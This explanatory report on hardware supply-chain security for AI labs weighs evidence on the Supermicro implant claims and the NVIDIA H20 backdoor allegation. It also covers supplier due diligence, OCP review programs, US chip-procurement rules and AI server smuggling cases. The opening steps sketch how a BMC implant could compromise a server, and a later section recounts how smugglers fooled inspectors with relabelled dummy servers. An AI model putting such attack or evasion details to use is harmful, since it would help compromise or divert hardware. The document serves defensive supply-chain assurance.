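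1. As the BMC starts, it reads its firmware over the four wires.
2. The implant changes a small part of the code on the way.
3. The changed code makes the BMC fetch its operating system over the network, from a computer the attacker controls.
4. The BMC, now running the attacker's software, reads and changes the main server's memory and sends data out.

The implant would need very little computing power because the BMC would do the rest of the work. The board used ASPEED's AST2400, one of the two BMC chips later affected by Pantsdown, and Markettos saw no sign that it checked the firmware's signature. He warned that step 3 would work only if the firmware allowed the BMC to start over the network, which he had not confirmed. The animation might have been an artist's guess. He concluded that the story seemed plausible but rested on "few facts, and much supposition".

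### The technical objections

The simplest objection, made by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), is that spies had easier, more effective and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Someone with access to the factory could load altered BMC firmware. A chip would have the advantage of staying in place when customers replace the factory's firmware, as they often do. But altered firmware can sometimes survive an update too, as Binarly later found on Supermicro boards.

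The chip would also have needed a way to send data out. At most large operators, the management network has no route to the internet, and anyone checking the logs would see an attempt to reach it. Joe Grand, a hardware expert quoted by Bloomberg, said afterward that people should have seen the traffic. An altered BMC might avoid the management network by sending data through the server's main network port, but that takes more complex code, and companies such as Apple and Amazon watch those connections too.

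Adding a chip would also complicate the factory work. The chip needs its own connections, so someone would have to change the board's layout files and reprogram the machines that place the parts. If only some customers were meant to get altered boards, the factory would have to make two versions and send each to the right place. None of this is impossible for a government, but each step would involve more people who could reveal the operation and increase the chance that an altered board reaches the wrong customer.

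Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist also named in the story, made the most damaging criticism of the reporting. He had explained to Bloomberg how hardware implants work in theory. According to Fleishman, Fitzpatrick later said that the scenario in the story "didn't make sense" and matched his hypothetical examples so closely that the details seemed to have come from his conversations with Bloomberg.

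A few days after the first story, Bloomberg published another about a different attack, citing Yossi Appleboum by name. In an interview for ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*, Appleboum said he had told Bloomberg that the problem affected many manufacturers, not just Supermicro. He also thought the tampering had probably happened in transit, not in the factory. He believes that hardware attacks are real, but his account fits poorly with a story about Supermicro's factories.

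### The denials

These denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. It also said that Topsy, one of its businesses, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, and that its Siri voice assistant had never run on them.

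Apple guessed that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected software driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and judged the infection accidental. The guess is reasonable but unproven, because an infected driver on one machine is very different from the custom chips Bloomberg reported at 30 companies.

In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*, Amazon Web Services denied ever finding modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system. Supermicro hired an outside security firm to examine its products and said the firm found no malicious chips. OVH, a large French web host that uses many Supermicro boards, also investigated and reported no tampering.

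The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, and Britain's cybersecurity agency backed Apple and Amazon. Supermicro (2021) later collected on-the-record comments from other officials, choosing ones that helped its case. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA was "befuddled" by the report.

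The companies had reason to hide a real attack because they could have lost customers, and the government might have wanted to protect an investigation. However, Apple and Amazon are listed companies that would have risked lawsuits by lying to investors in such detail. Officials with a secret to protect could have declined to comment, as the FBI and Coats's office did when Bloomberg first asked, but both later publicly cast doubt on the story.

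### Bloomberg's second story and where the dispute stands

Bloomberg stood by the story, telling Fleishman that it had spent more than a year on it and conducted over 100 interviews, and that 17 sources had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". It is unclear from that wording how many of the 17 had seen a chip or said that one existed. ServeTheHome's count of the sources includes six former Supermicro employees whom the story quoted about the languages spoken at the company. The story did not say that they had seen tampering.

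In February 2021, Bloomberg published a longer account that described the first story as only part of "a larger chain of events". According to Data Center Dynamics, its main allegations included that the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards. Bloomberg also alleged that the FBI opened an investigation in 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers, and that Intel was the victim of a related attack in 2014.

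The three allegations are of different kinds. The first concerns added hardware, and the second concerns an investigation whose outcome Bloomberg did not know. The third, about Intel, seems to concern software rather than a chip, because Supermicro's reply mentioned an old website for updates that it had since replaced with a more secure one. Treating the three as one body of evidence may make the case for altered boards look stronger than it is.

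The new story had one better source, Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, who gave his name and said that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips on Supermicro boards. He recalled hearing that the chip "was blended into the trace on a multilayered board" (a trace is a thin copper line that carries signals). Quinn did not claim to have seen the chip.

His account persuaded Schneier, who wrote "I seem to have been wrong" in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*. Schneier added in the comments that he knew the Defense Department believed the threat was real and was funding research into defenses. This is evidence of official concern about hardware attacks, but it does not show that the department had suffered one. Several of Schneier's readers objected that a chip inside a trace would need power and several connections of its own, and could disturb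 the signal.

Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, criticized the new story's "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" (Hackett, 2021, *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*). The indirect sourcing matters more than the number of sources, because several of the people quoted in 2021 said that the FBI had briefed them. If ten people attended briefings based on one mistaken report, a journalist could interview all ten and still have only one source. Krebs had heard similar claims about Supermicro earlier in 2018, tried hard to verify them and failed. The story was evidently circulating before Bloomberg published it, but that does not show whether it was true.

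Supermicro again denied the allegations. It said no government agency, partner or customer had ever contacted it about the alleged investigations, and that some of the agencies named in the story still used its products. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident it was asked about had occurred.

The 2018 claims rest only on anonymous sources, the lowest grade of evidence. Quinn's account puts the 2021 claims slightly higher, but still below the grade for a named witness, because he was repeating what others had told him. Bloomberg alleged thousands of altered boards, but none has become public. Schneier objected eight weeks after the 2018 story that someone would have photographed the chip by then. His objection was reasonable at the time and is much stronger now that eight years have passed. Bloomberg had not retracted either story when Hackett wrote, and it does not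 seem to have done so since.

The story probably began with a smaller incident, such as altered firmware or a single doctored board, that people exaggerated as they retold it. It seems unlikely that the servers of almost 30 companies contained custom chips, though an independent laboratory's examination of a board with a documented history could still change that assessment.

The story affected Supermicro's supply chain whether or not it was true. In 2019, the company told its suppliers to move motherboard production out of China to reassure customers, mainly those connected with the US government. Zafar's *Apple’s ‘Spy’ Server Supplier Super Micro Moving Production From China* cites a Nikkei Asian Review report for this. The move is evidence that customers were worried, but it doesn't show whether any hardware was altered in the factories.

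### China's allegation about NVIDIA's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contained mature technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World (2025). The regulator did not name the experts. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked NVIDIA to submit proof.

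In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025), NVIDIA said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It later repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also argued against proposals to require such features.

The official summons is well documented, but the claim about the chip comes from unnamed experts, so it gets the same grade as Bloomberg's 2018 story. In both cases, people on one side of a rivalry accused the other side's government or industry, the accused company flatly denied the claim, and nobody publicly produced a chip or code that would prove it. The nationality of the accused is not enough reason to believe one claim and dismiss the other.

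The H20 claim should be easier to test, because China has the chips and many engineers who could examine them. If they found a hidden shutdown function, the regulator would have a strong motive to publish the finding. But the engineers could miss a function built into the circuits, and outsiders cannot check NVIDIA's denial without access to the design.

The regulator also pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. This is better evidence that some Americans wanted such features than that NVIDIA had already built them in. If the chips could already report their location to the US government, lawmakers would not have needed to ask for this, and officials would have had less reason to hide trackers in boxes. This counts against the claim but does not disprove it, since NVIDIA could have kept the features secret from both groups.

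Any backdoor of this kind would come from the chip's design, so the ODM that puts an H20 into a server would not be at fault.

### Where the proven cases happened

| Case | Grade of the main claim | Where the change happened | ODM at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Catalyst switches | Physical sample | Before sale to the IT company, by counterfeiters | No |
| Aksoy's Cisco devices | Court finding | Between first sale and resale | No |
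| NSA interdiction | Official document | In transit | No |
| Trackers in AI servers | Anonymous sources | Unknown, perhaps in transit | No sign of it |
| Supermicro | Anonymous sources and one second-hand witness | Contractors' factories, if at all | Only if the claim is true |
| NVIDIA H20 | Unnamed experts | Chip design, if at all | No |

None of the three well-proven cases involved an AI server or tampering at the genuine manufacturer's factory. They give a buyer more reason to worry about unofficial sellers and the delivery route than about workers at Foxconn or Quanta. The pattern may partly reflect which secrets have leaked, though. Snowden leaked the NSA's documents, and no comparable leak has revealed what Chinese intelligence does inside factories.

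### Why so few cases are public

A small number of known cases is weak evidence that hardware is safe. Spies design implants to escape notice, and a typical server board has hundreds of chips, of which a single malicious one is enough. Searching for it is slow and expensive, so few buyers try, and detection methods can miss implants. Krebs noted that most of the US government's efforts to police the supply chain seemed focused on counterfeits rather than hidden spying components.

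Governments also have reasons to keep such incidents quiet. Krebs wrote that the military tends to classify them quickly. A government that finds an implant may want to study it, feed it false information or conceal how the implant was found. The public did not learn of the NSA's operations until almost four years after the 2010 article, and then from a leak rather than from a customer who had opened a router.

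Krebs gave an example that may belong in this category. More than ten years earlier, a source he considered extremely well placed had told him that a Chinese company made a component for internet-connected printers that secretly copied every document and sent it to a server allegedly controlled by hackers aligned with the Chinese government. Officials had reportedly put the company on a list of forbidden suppliers. The story is plausible, but it has the lowest grade of proof, and outsiders can do little to verify it.

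But the same silence is not evidence that implants are common, because it would also be expected if there were very few of them. Treating every missing sample as a sign of a good cover-up makes the claim that implants are common impossible to disprove.

Even fairly poor inspections would expose widespread tampering if enough people carried them out, but good inspections could easily miss a few altered machines. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 randomly chosen servers and never miss an implant. If one server in 10,000 has an implant, they still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If one in 100 has one, that chance is less than one in 20,000. Real inspectors miss things, and if they notice only one implant in ten, the chances of finding nothing rise to about 99% and 37%.

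Attackers have reason to use hardware implants sparingly. Each one is another chance for a repair technician, a second-hand buyer or a laboratory to find it, and one discovery would alert every other customer. A government that wants access to many servers can more easily exploit an unpatched BMC flaw or use a stolen signing key, neither of which leaves a strange component behind. Altering hardware makes more sense against a few valuable targets that keep their firmware up to date and their management networks closed. A leading AI developer fits that description much better than an ordinary company buying a few servers, so it would learn little about its own risk from clean inspections of other companies' machines.

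## How a buyer investigates a hardware supplier

Supplier due diligence means investigating a supplier's ownership, practices, products and sub-tier suppliers before and while buying from it. Sub-tier suppliers are the supplier's own suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. An ODM's sub-tier suppliers include the designer of its BMC chip and the company that licenses the firmware to it.

A buyer has to ask about problems that a brochure will not mention, such as a poorly guarded signing key or a fix that the manufacturer never announced. Because a supplier that wants the sale may give a flattering answer, the buyer also needs records that would be hard to invent. *SR-3*, a guide from UpGuard, which sells software for assessing vendors, warns against treating a completed questionnaire as proof and suggests asking for the supplier's own supply-chain security plan, a list of critical components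 and their sources, and its procedures for vetting new suppliers.

### The NIST guide and the SL5 draft

The main US guide to managing supply-chain risk is NIST's Special Publication 800-161, Revision 1. The public draft of that revision, *Cyber Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems*, covers how to identify, assess and reduce these risks at all levels of an organization. NIST writes such guides mainly for federal agencies, but any company can follow them. A related NIST catalog, SP 800-53, lists individual security controls. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management* reproduces one of them, SR-3, under which an organization sets up a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain. The organization fills in blanks in the control to specify which systems the process covers and who is responsible. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management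 Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) replaced a 2006 NIST guide to writing such plans.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed standard of protection for AI systems against the most capable state attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft in March. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Five of the draft's controls deal directly with suppliers:

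- keep an inventory of suppliers (SR-13)
- assess and review them (SR-6)
- pass security requirements down to sub-tier suppliers (SR-3(3))
- screen the people who develop the product (SA-21)
- buy from a diverse set of sources (SR-3(1))

The SL5 guidance on all five starts with an instruction to apply SP 800-161 Revision 1 and adds only a sentence or two, so the draft contributes little of its own on how to investigate an ODM. It says a lab should rescreen its own staff every 13 to 18 months but leaves the interval for reviewing suppliers blank. The draft is only version 0.1, and its more original hardware requirements concern accelerators. Still, a lab that wants to meet SL5 has to start from a guide written for ordinary agencies and decide for itself how much stricter to be against an attacker with a billion-dollar budget.

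### Ranking parts and finding their makers

A server has too many parts for a buyer to investigate every maker, so the buyer first ranks the parts by the harm they could do. Components that run code or carry the model's data belong at the top. These include the BMC, the memory chip that holds its firmware, the root of trust, the network cards and the accelerators. Power supplies come lower, since a bad one can shut a server down but cannot easily read model weights. The buyer should ask the supplier for a diagram of how the components connect and a list of those that store or run firmware. It is a bad sign if the supplier ranks parts by price, because the memory chip that holds the BMC's firmware belongs near the top but costs very little.

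The buyer then needs to know who makes the critical parts. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical components and their manufacturers. A useful HBOM gives exact part numbers, matches the board revision on order, and names the substitutes that the ODM may fit when a part runs short. When researchers disclose a flaw in a chip, a buyer with this list can find the affected servers in minutes. A list is inadequate if it names distributors instead of manufacturers, or if it omits substitutes and the ODM hasn't promised to stop production when a part runs out.

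A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is only the supplier's account of which parts the factory should have fitted. Someone who adds an implant will leave it off the list, but an inspector can check the hardware against the list for parts that should not be there.

The SL5 draft's supplier inventory can be much less detailed. Under the control's text, it covers only direct suppliers and records the contract, the product, the system that uses it and how critical that system is. A lab that buys every server from one ODM could satisfy the control with a single line. Thiergart and colleagues do ask for an inventory of "all suppliers" and for due diligence on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. They do not explain how to get answers from a company that far down the chain, which may never have heard of the lab.

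Mapping the makers also shows whether two ODMs are independent or both rely on ASPEED chips and AMI firmware. Even if they are independent, buying from both makes it more likely that at least some servers are compromised. Suppose each ODM has a 5% chance of an undetected compromise. Splitting the fleet between two ODMs raises the chance of at least one compromise from 5% to almost 10%, but cuts the chance that the whole fleet is compromised from 5% to 0.25%. That should suit a lab that mainly fears sabotage or late deliveries. It is less suitable for a lab that fears theft, if an attacker could reach the weights through a single compromised server.

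### Owners, factories and developers

NIST's control on supplier reviews lists foreign ownership, control or influence as a factor to consider. The buyer should request the shareholder register, the names of the people who ultimately own large stakes, a list of directors, and details of government loans and subsidies. The buyer should also request these records for any subsidiary or contractor that writes firmware, and compare them all with public company registries. A stock listing in Taipei is not enough assurance, because a listed ODM can hire a firmware contractor anywhere. Foreign ownership alone is a weak reason to reject a supplier, but the case for rejection is much stronger if an owner can have firmware changed without anyone else's approval.

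An audit should cover the factory and the offices where engineers write and sign firmware. The buyer needs the address of every site, including those of subcontractors used in busy periods. During the visit, the auditor can pick 20 serial numbers and ask for each machine's production record, showing which station loaded the firmware, which version it loaded and who was logged in. This is a better test than a guided tour because the factory cannot prepare for serial numbers it has not seen. A certificate for a different site is inadequate, as is an audit that covered only the factory's network and ignored the product.

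Developer screening is harder for an outsider to check. NIST's control lists clearances, background checks, citizenship and nationality as possible criteria, and calls for the developer to name everyone authorized to work on the product. Thiergart and colleagues go further and assign outside developers to the same sensitivity levels as the lab's own staff. Taken literally, this would require an ODM's engineers to fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. Many would refuse, and local privacy or employment law might restrict its use.

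A lab can more realistically ask the ODM to screen the few people who can approve code or sign releases, and to show dated records of the screening with private details removed. A supplier that cannot say how many people have this access fails this check, whatever its screening policy.

### Firmware, keys and repairs

The buyer should ask for its own engineers, or an outside firm under a confidentiality agreement, to review the firmware's source code. It should also request a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in the firmware and their versions. "Our code is proprietary" is a bad answer, because a confidentiality agreement protects the code. A test report without a firmware version number is nearly as bad, because the buyer can't tell whether it covers the firmware on the machines being delivered.

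A buyer asks who can sign a release, where the manufacturer keeps the signing key, and how it would replace the key after a theft. The manufacturer can support its answers with a record of how it created the key, a list of people with access, and a log of every signature. A careful manufacturer keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. A manufacturer that cannot say how many times it used the key last month would probably not notice if a thief used it.

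To check how quickly an ODM fixes serious flaws, the buyer can ask, for each of the last ten, when the chip or firmware vendor released its patch, when the ODM released a fix for each model, and when the ODM told customers. Past delays at QCT and Supermicro show why the dates should cover every model and every attempted fix. If an ODM reports no serious flaws, it is probably not looking for them.

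### Contracts and reassessment

A buyer can make a supplier's answers enforceable by writing them into the contract. For an ODM, the main duties are to fix serious flaws by a deadline, report break-ins, get approval before changing a critical part or factory, and admit auditors at short notice. The contract should also require the ODM to deposit its source code and build tools with a third party, so that the buyer can maintain the firmware if the ODM stops doing so. A promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" is a poor substitute for a repair deadline because it gives the buyer no date to enforce.

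The ODM then has to impose the same duties on its sub-tier suppliers, a practice contract managers call flow-down. The buyer should ask to see a signed subcontract with the prices removed, since a promise to pass the terms on proves little. Flow-down works less well with a dominant supplier. A mid-sized ODM can probably make a small firmware contractor accept an audit, but it may not be able to make ASPEED accept one. The buyer usually has no contract with the sub-tier supplier, so it can enforce its terms only through the ODM.

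The findings also go out of date. Last year's certificate is not enough to answer a question about this year's factory. A new owner, factory, firmware contractor or substitute chip can change the findings within a week, so each should prompt a fresh review in addition to the annual one. The buyer should require the supplier to report these changes, and should compare those reports with news coverage, company registries and the parts in each delivery.

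### What outside reviews cover

Few buyers have the staff to review every firmware package, and manufacturers rarely want dozens of customers reading their source code. The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program lets many customers use one outside review. The project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists cutting duplicate audits among the program's aims.

The manufacturer hires a security company that the project has approved. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from inside one of these companies, NCC Group. The manufacturer supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and board layouts, and makes its engineers available. The reviewers first work out who might attack the device and how. They then examine it at up to three levels:

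1. flaws that could compromise a component, mostly by reading source code
2. the way components interact, including which ones trust each other
3. resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power to make it skip a security check

The manufacturer gets a detailed private report, chooses what to fix, and can ask for a retest. The reviewers publish a short report only if the manufacturer asks. Later firmware versions need only a review of the changes. IOActive, another approved reviewer, expects this to take 75–90% less code-review effort (*OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*).

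Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody "passes" or "fails" a S.A.F.E. review, and a published report may list flaws that are still open. The Open Compute Project nevertheless calls reviewed devices "approved" and gives their makers a logo. A buyer who sees the logo should read the report, check that it covers the firmware version being ordered, and ask for the private version of the report. If there is no public report, the manufacturer may never have commissioned a review, or it may have withheld the report because it disliked the result.

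Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE* says the short reports appear beside approved devices on the project's online marketplace. The products with public reports include:

- an SK hynix storage product, the PE9x10, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026)
- the firmware of Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, which NCC Group reviewed
- the Community Editions of AMI's UEFI and BMC firmware, both from 2024, which AMI (2025) called the first approvals for an independent firmware vendor

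Microsoft says AMD was also among the first companies to prototype a short report, for its MI300X accelerators. None of these products is a complete server from an ODM.

AMI's case shows why the exact product matters. The December 2024 review covered MegaRAC Community Edition, but the Redfish login flaw that Eclypsium disclosed three months later was in a different edition, MegaRAC SPx. A buyer who read only "AMI" and "S.A.F.E. approved" could easily have assumed the review covered the firmware on its servers.

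Until January 2026, S.A.F.E. offered a way to review a device but no guidance on what a manufacturer should build, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* points out. The project then published S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of requirements for different types of product. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets them out, and several address failures that researchers have found in server firmware:

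| S.O.L.I.D. requirement | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No factory password shared between devices | MegaRAC's default password |
| Standard defenses against memory attacks | Defenses missing from the MegaRAC code that NVIDIA's team broke into |
| A dedicated root of trust and measurement of all firmware that affects security | Supermicro's root of trust, which did not check the BMC's kernel |
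| Customers can update processor microcode without the board maker | Fixes that wait for each manufacturer in the chain |

S.O.L.I.D. also requires a S.A.F.E. review with a published short report, an SBOM for every release, and a documented process for telling customers about flaws. Hummel would prefer devices to check two firmware signatures, one from the vendor and one from the customer. A thief who had only the ODM's key could not pass that check.

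The requirements are a good basis for a contract, but they do not cover ownership or factory security, and they do not oblige the vendor to provide an HBOM. Hummel describes them as practical requirements, not definite specifications, so a buyer would need to add numbers, such as how many days the vendor has to fix a flaw.

ISO/IEC 20243, an international version of the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard, sets out practices for manufacturers to keep counterfeit and maliciously altered parts out of products throughout their lives. NASA SEWP (2021), a US government purchasing program, compared it with SP 800-161 and other federal guidance and concluded that buyers of high-impact systems needed clearer advice. An ISO/IEC 20243 certificate is some evidence that a manufacturer has organized its purchasing and engineering sensibly, but it does not show that anyone examined the firmware of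 a particular server. The buyer should also check which factories and product lines the certificate covers.

IOActive's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 OCP APAC Summit* (2026) reports growing interest in S.A.F.E. among device makers at a meeting in Taipei in August. IOActive sells S.A.F.E. reviews, so a longer list of published reports, especially for complete servers, would be better evidence that ODMs are taking part.

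### The legal minimum in the United States

No general US law requires a private company to investigate its server manufacturer this thoroughly. The main legal duties apply to companies that sell to the federal government, and they concern particular Chinese manufacturers.

Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications equipment and services from Huawei, ZTE and some other companies. It also restricts contracts with companies that use such equipment, so an AI lab with federal customers has to check its own network. The 2023 act extends this approach to chips in Section 5949, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *(Don’t) Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2024). Section 5949 names three Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, which makes chips for other companies; CXMT, which makes computer memory; and YMTC, which makes storage chips.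 From December 23, 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include the covered chips.

FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), published on February 17, proposes a rule for applying Section 5949. The council, which writes the US government's purchasing rules, took comments until April 20. Under the proposal, a company that wants to sell electronics to an agency must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips came from and certify the result. It may search government and supplier websites or use a due diligence tool, and ask its suppliers if those sources are not enough. It must also put the requirement into its subcontracts and report a banned chip within 72 hours of discovery, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days.

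There are several exceptions. Agencies can keep equipment they already have and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source get another year, until December 23, 2028. Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to two years at a time.

The FAR Council considered requiring documents such as HBOMs as proof but decided against it for now, citing the likely cost and how little the industry uses them. The Box Commons, a small group developing its own verification standards, objects that the rule does not require independent audits either. Its *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026) argues that a company at the top of the supply chain cannot see whether a distant supplier used a banned chipmaker. It adds that contractors under Section 889 certified in good faith and were sometimes wrong. The comment gives no specific cases, and the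 group would benefit if the government accepted outside verification, as the comment proposes.

But the council's own figures support the objection. It expects 45,900 direct contractors to spend about $51.3 million on reasonable inquiries in the first year, or roughly $1,120 each. It expects 229,500 subcontractors and suppliers to spend about $87.2 million, or $380 each. For a supplier, $380 might pay for half a day's work, enough to search some websites and email a supplier of its own but not to trace the chips on a server board.

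Cost is the best argument for the council's approach. If an HBOM cost each of those suppliers $10,000, an assumed figure, the total would be about $2.3 billion, more than the $1.86 billion the council expects the whole rule to cost over ten years. Many of the suppliers sell products far simpler than an AI server. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the reasonable inquiry but wants companies to document their inquiries. It also wants to shield companies from civil liability when they report problems, including companies that inquired properly and still missed a banned chip. This protection encourages honest reports, but it could also encourage shallow inquiries unless the government sets a clear minimum.

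A lab buying from two or three ODMs does not have to question 229,500 suppliers, so it can reasonably demand much more than the rule requires. The rule is also narrow, since a server with no chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC would satisfy it even if the BMC had a default password and the ODM had lost its signing key.

### How smugglers got past customer checks

Prosecutions in 2026 over AI servers diverted to China show how people can defeat declarations and site visits. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of evading export controls by sending servers to forbidden customers, and nobody has alleged that they tampered with the machines. The manufacturers were investigating their customers, the reverse of supplier due diligence, but both kinds of investigation rely on similar evidence, which people can fake in the same ways.

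The US case began in March. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. It also alleges that the defendants and the company's executives prepared false records to support the claim, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

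The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a US government inspection, two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies. An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with the invoice would have found no discrepancy.

The manufacturer is Supermicro, which is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Supermicro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

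On August 24, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one NVIDIA employee and two from Supermicro, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The case concerns 130 Supermicro servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips. Seventy-four reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and the authorities stopped the other 56.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that buyers had to be on an NVIDIA whitelist, document who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. The main case has eight defendants, and the article describes another defendant in a related case.

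Prosecutors say each of these checks failed. The buyer, a server sales company called Flying Tiger Technology, got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means. The servers were supposedly going to a data center run by Chief Telecom. According to the prosecutors, the defendants knew the data center lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 of them. The NVIDIA manager allegedly told his company that someone had completed the required verification, and Supermicro agreed to the sale. The Associated Press also reports that some defendants allegedly set up fake websites.

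The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* describes the scheme as "documentary rather than technical". People responsible for the checks were allegedly helping the smugglers, so better forms would probably not have stopped it. An independent inspector might have stopped it by checking the data center's electricity supply. If each server draws about 14 kilowatts, 130 of them need 1.8 megawatts before cooling, and a grid connection is much harder to fake than a customer declaration.

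A lab investigating an ODM should not rely on the ODM's salesperson to vouch for the factory, or on its own purchasing manager if he earns a bonus for fast delivery. At least some evidence should come from a source the supplier does not control, such as a company registry, a power company or a chip vendor's shipping records. Visitors can check whether a machine is real by switching it on and running a cryptographic test, which a dummy with the right sticker would fail.

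A signed declaration may not stop someone determined to lie, but it can make the lie easier to punish. The false paperwork was useful to prosecutors in Taiwan, where AFP (2026) reports that breaking the US export restrictions is not a crime and the main charges are forgery and breach of trust. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab wants 10,000 GPU servers from Northpier, a fictional Taiwanese ODM. At the recent average price of nearly $170,200, the order would cost about $1.7 billion, which is large enough that Northpier's engineers will answer the lab's questions in detail. A company buying 50 servers might have to rely on published reviews. The lab asks five questions.

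| Question | Documents requested | Northpier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes each part that stores or runs firmware? | HBOM for the board revision on order, including substitutes | Names every maker and two substitutes for one memory chip |
| Who owns Northpier and its firmware contractor? | Shareholder registers and lists of directors | Matches the public registries |
| Where will Northpier build the servers? | Site list and production records for 20 serial numbers picked by the lab | Finds 19 records that day and explains the missing one |
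| Who can sign BMC firmware, and how? | Record of the key's creation, access list and a year of signing logs | Fails |
| How quickly did Northpier fix its last ten serious flaws? | Dates of each vendor patch, fix and customer notice | Usually within 41 days, 97 at worst |

Northpier first answers the signing question with a two-page policy in which it promises to keep keys "in a secure environment". The lab asks again for the log, and an engineer admits on a call that there isn't one. The key is in a password-protected file on the server that builds the firmware, 11 people know the password, and Northpier uses the same key for four other customers.

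Any of the 11, or an intruder on the build server, could misuse the key without Northpier finding out, yet the policy alone would have been enough to pass a questionnaire.

The lab could reject Northpier, but its other answers are good and this problem is fairly cheap to fix. Instead, the lab makes the repair a condition of the first delivery and adds a clause to the contract:

> Supplier shall sign firmware for the Products only with a key that it creates in Buyer's presence, keeps in a hardware security module and uses for no other customer. Two employees whom Supplier has named to Buyer must approve each signature. Supplier shall send Buyer the signing log every month and shall report any suspected loss or misuse of the key within 72 hours. The Products must be able to accept a replacement key. Supplier shall impose the same duties on any subcontractor that signs firmware. Buyer may refuse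 deliveries and withhold payment while Supplier is in breach.

The clause requires a replaceable key because MSI could not simply change its stolen Boot Guard keys. The right to withhold payment is probably worth more than a right to damages. If Northpier's profit margin is 1.6%, like Wistron's, it will earn about $27 million on the order, far less than stolen model weights could cost the lab.

Each month, the lab compares the log with the firmware releases it has received. A signature that matches no release could come from a test or from someone misusing the key, and Northpier has to explain which. A dishonest employee could leave a signature out of the log, so the lab also checks the firmware on the servers that arrive.

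## Testing delivered hardware by inspection, sampling and attestation

A buyer can physically inspect a delivered server, or have its chips identify themselves and report their firmware in signed messages. Physical inspection can reveal undeclared parts, but it is slow, so most buyers can inspect only some of their machines. Signed reports take seconds and a buyer can collect them from every machine, but they cover only the parts that send them.

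### Physical tests

Like factory tests, basic acceptance tests offer negligible protection against a change that leaves normal behavior intact, as Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, point out. Four kinds of physical test look for the change itself:

| Test | What it can find | Cost | What it misses |
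|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Extra, missing or swapped parts on the surface | Minutes per board and a good camera | Anything inside the board or inside a chip's package |
| X-ray of the board | Changes in hidden layers and under chips | An X-ray machine and a skilled operator | Small changes to a chip's circuits |
| Electrical measurement | Parts that change the board's power wiring | A signal analyzer, probes and access to the bare board | Parts that draw no power from the board, and small changes inside chips |
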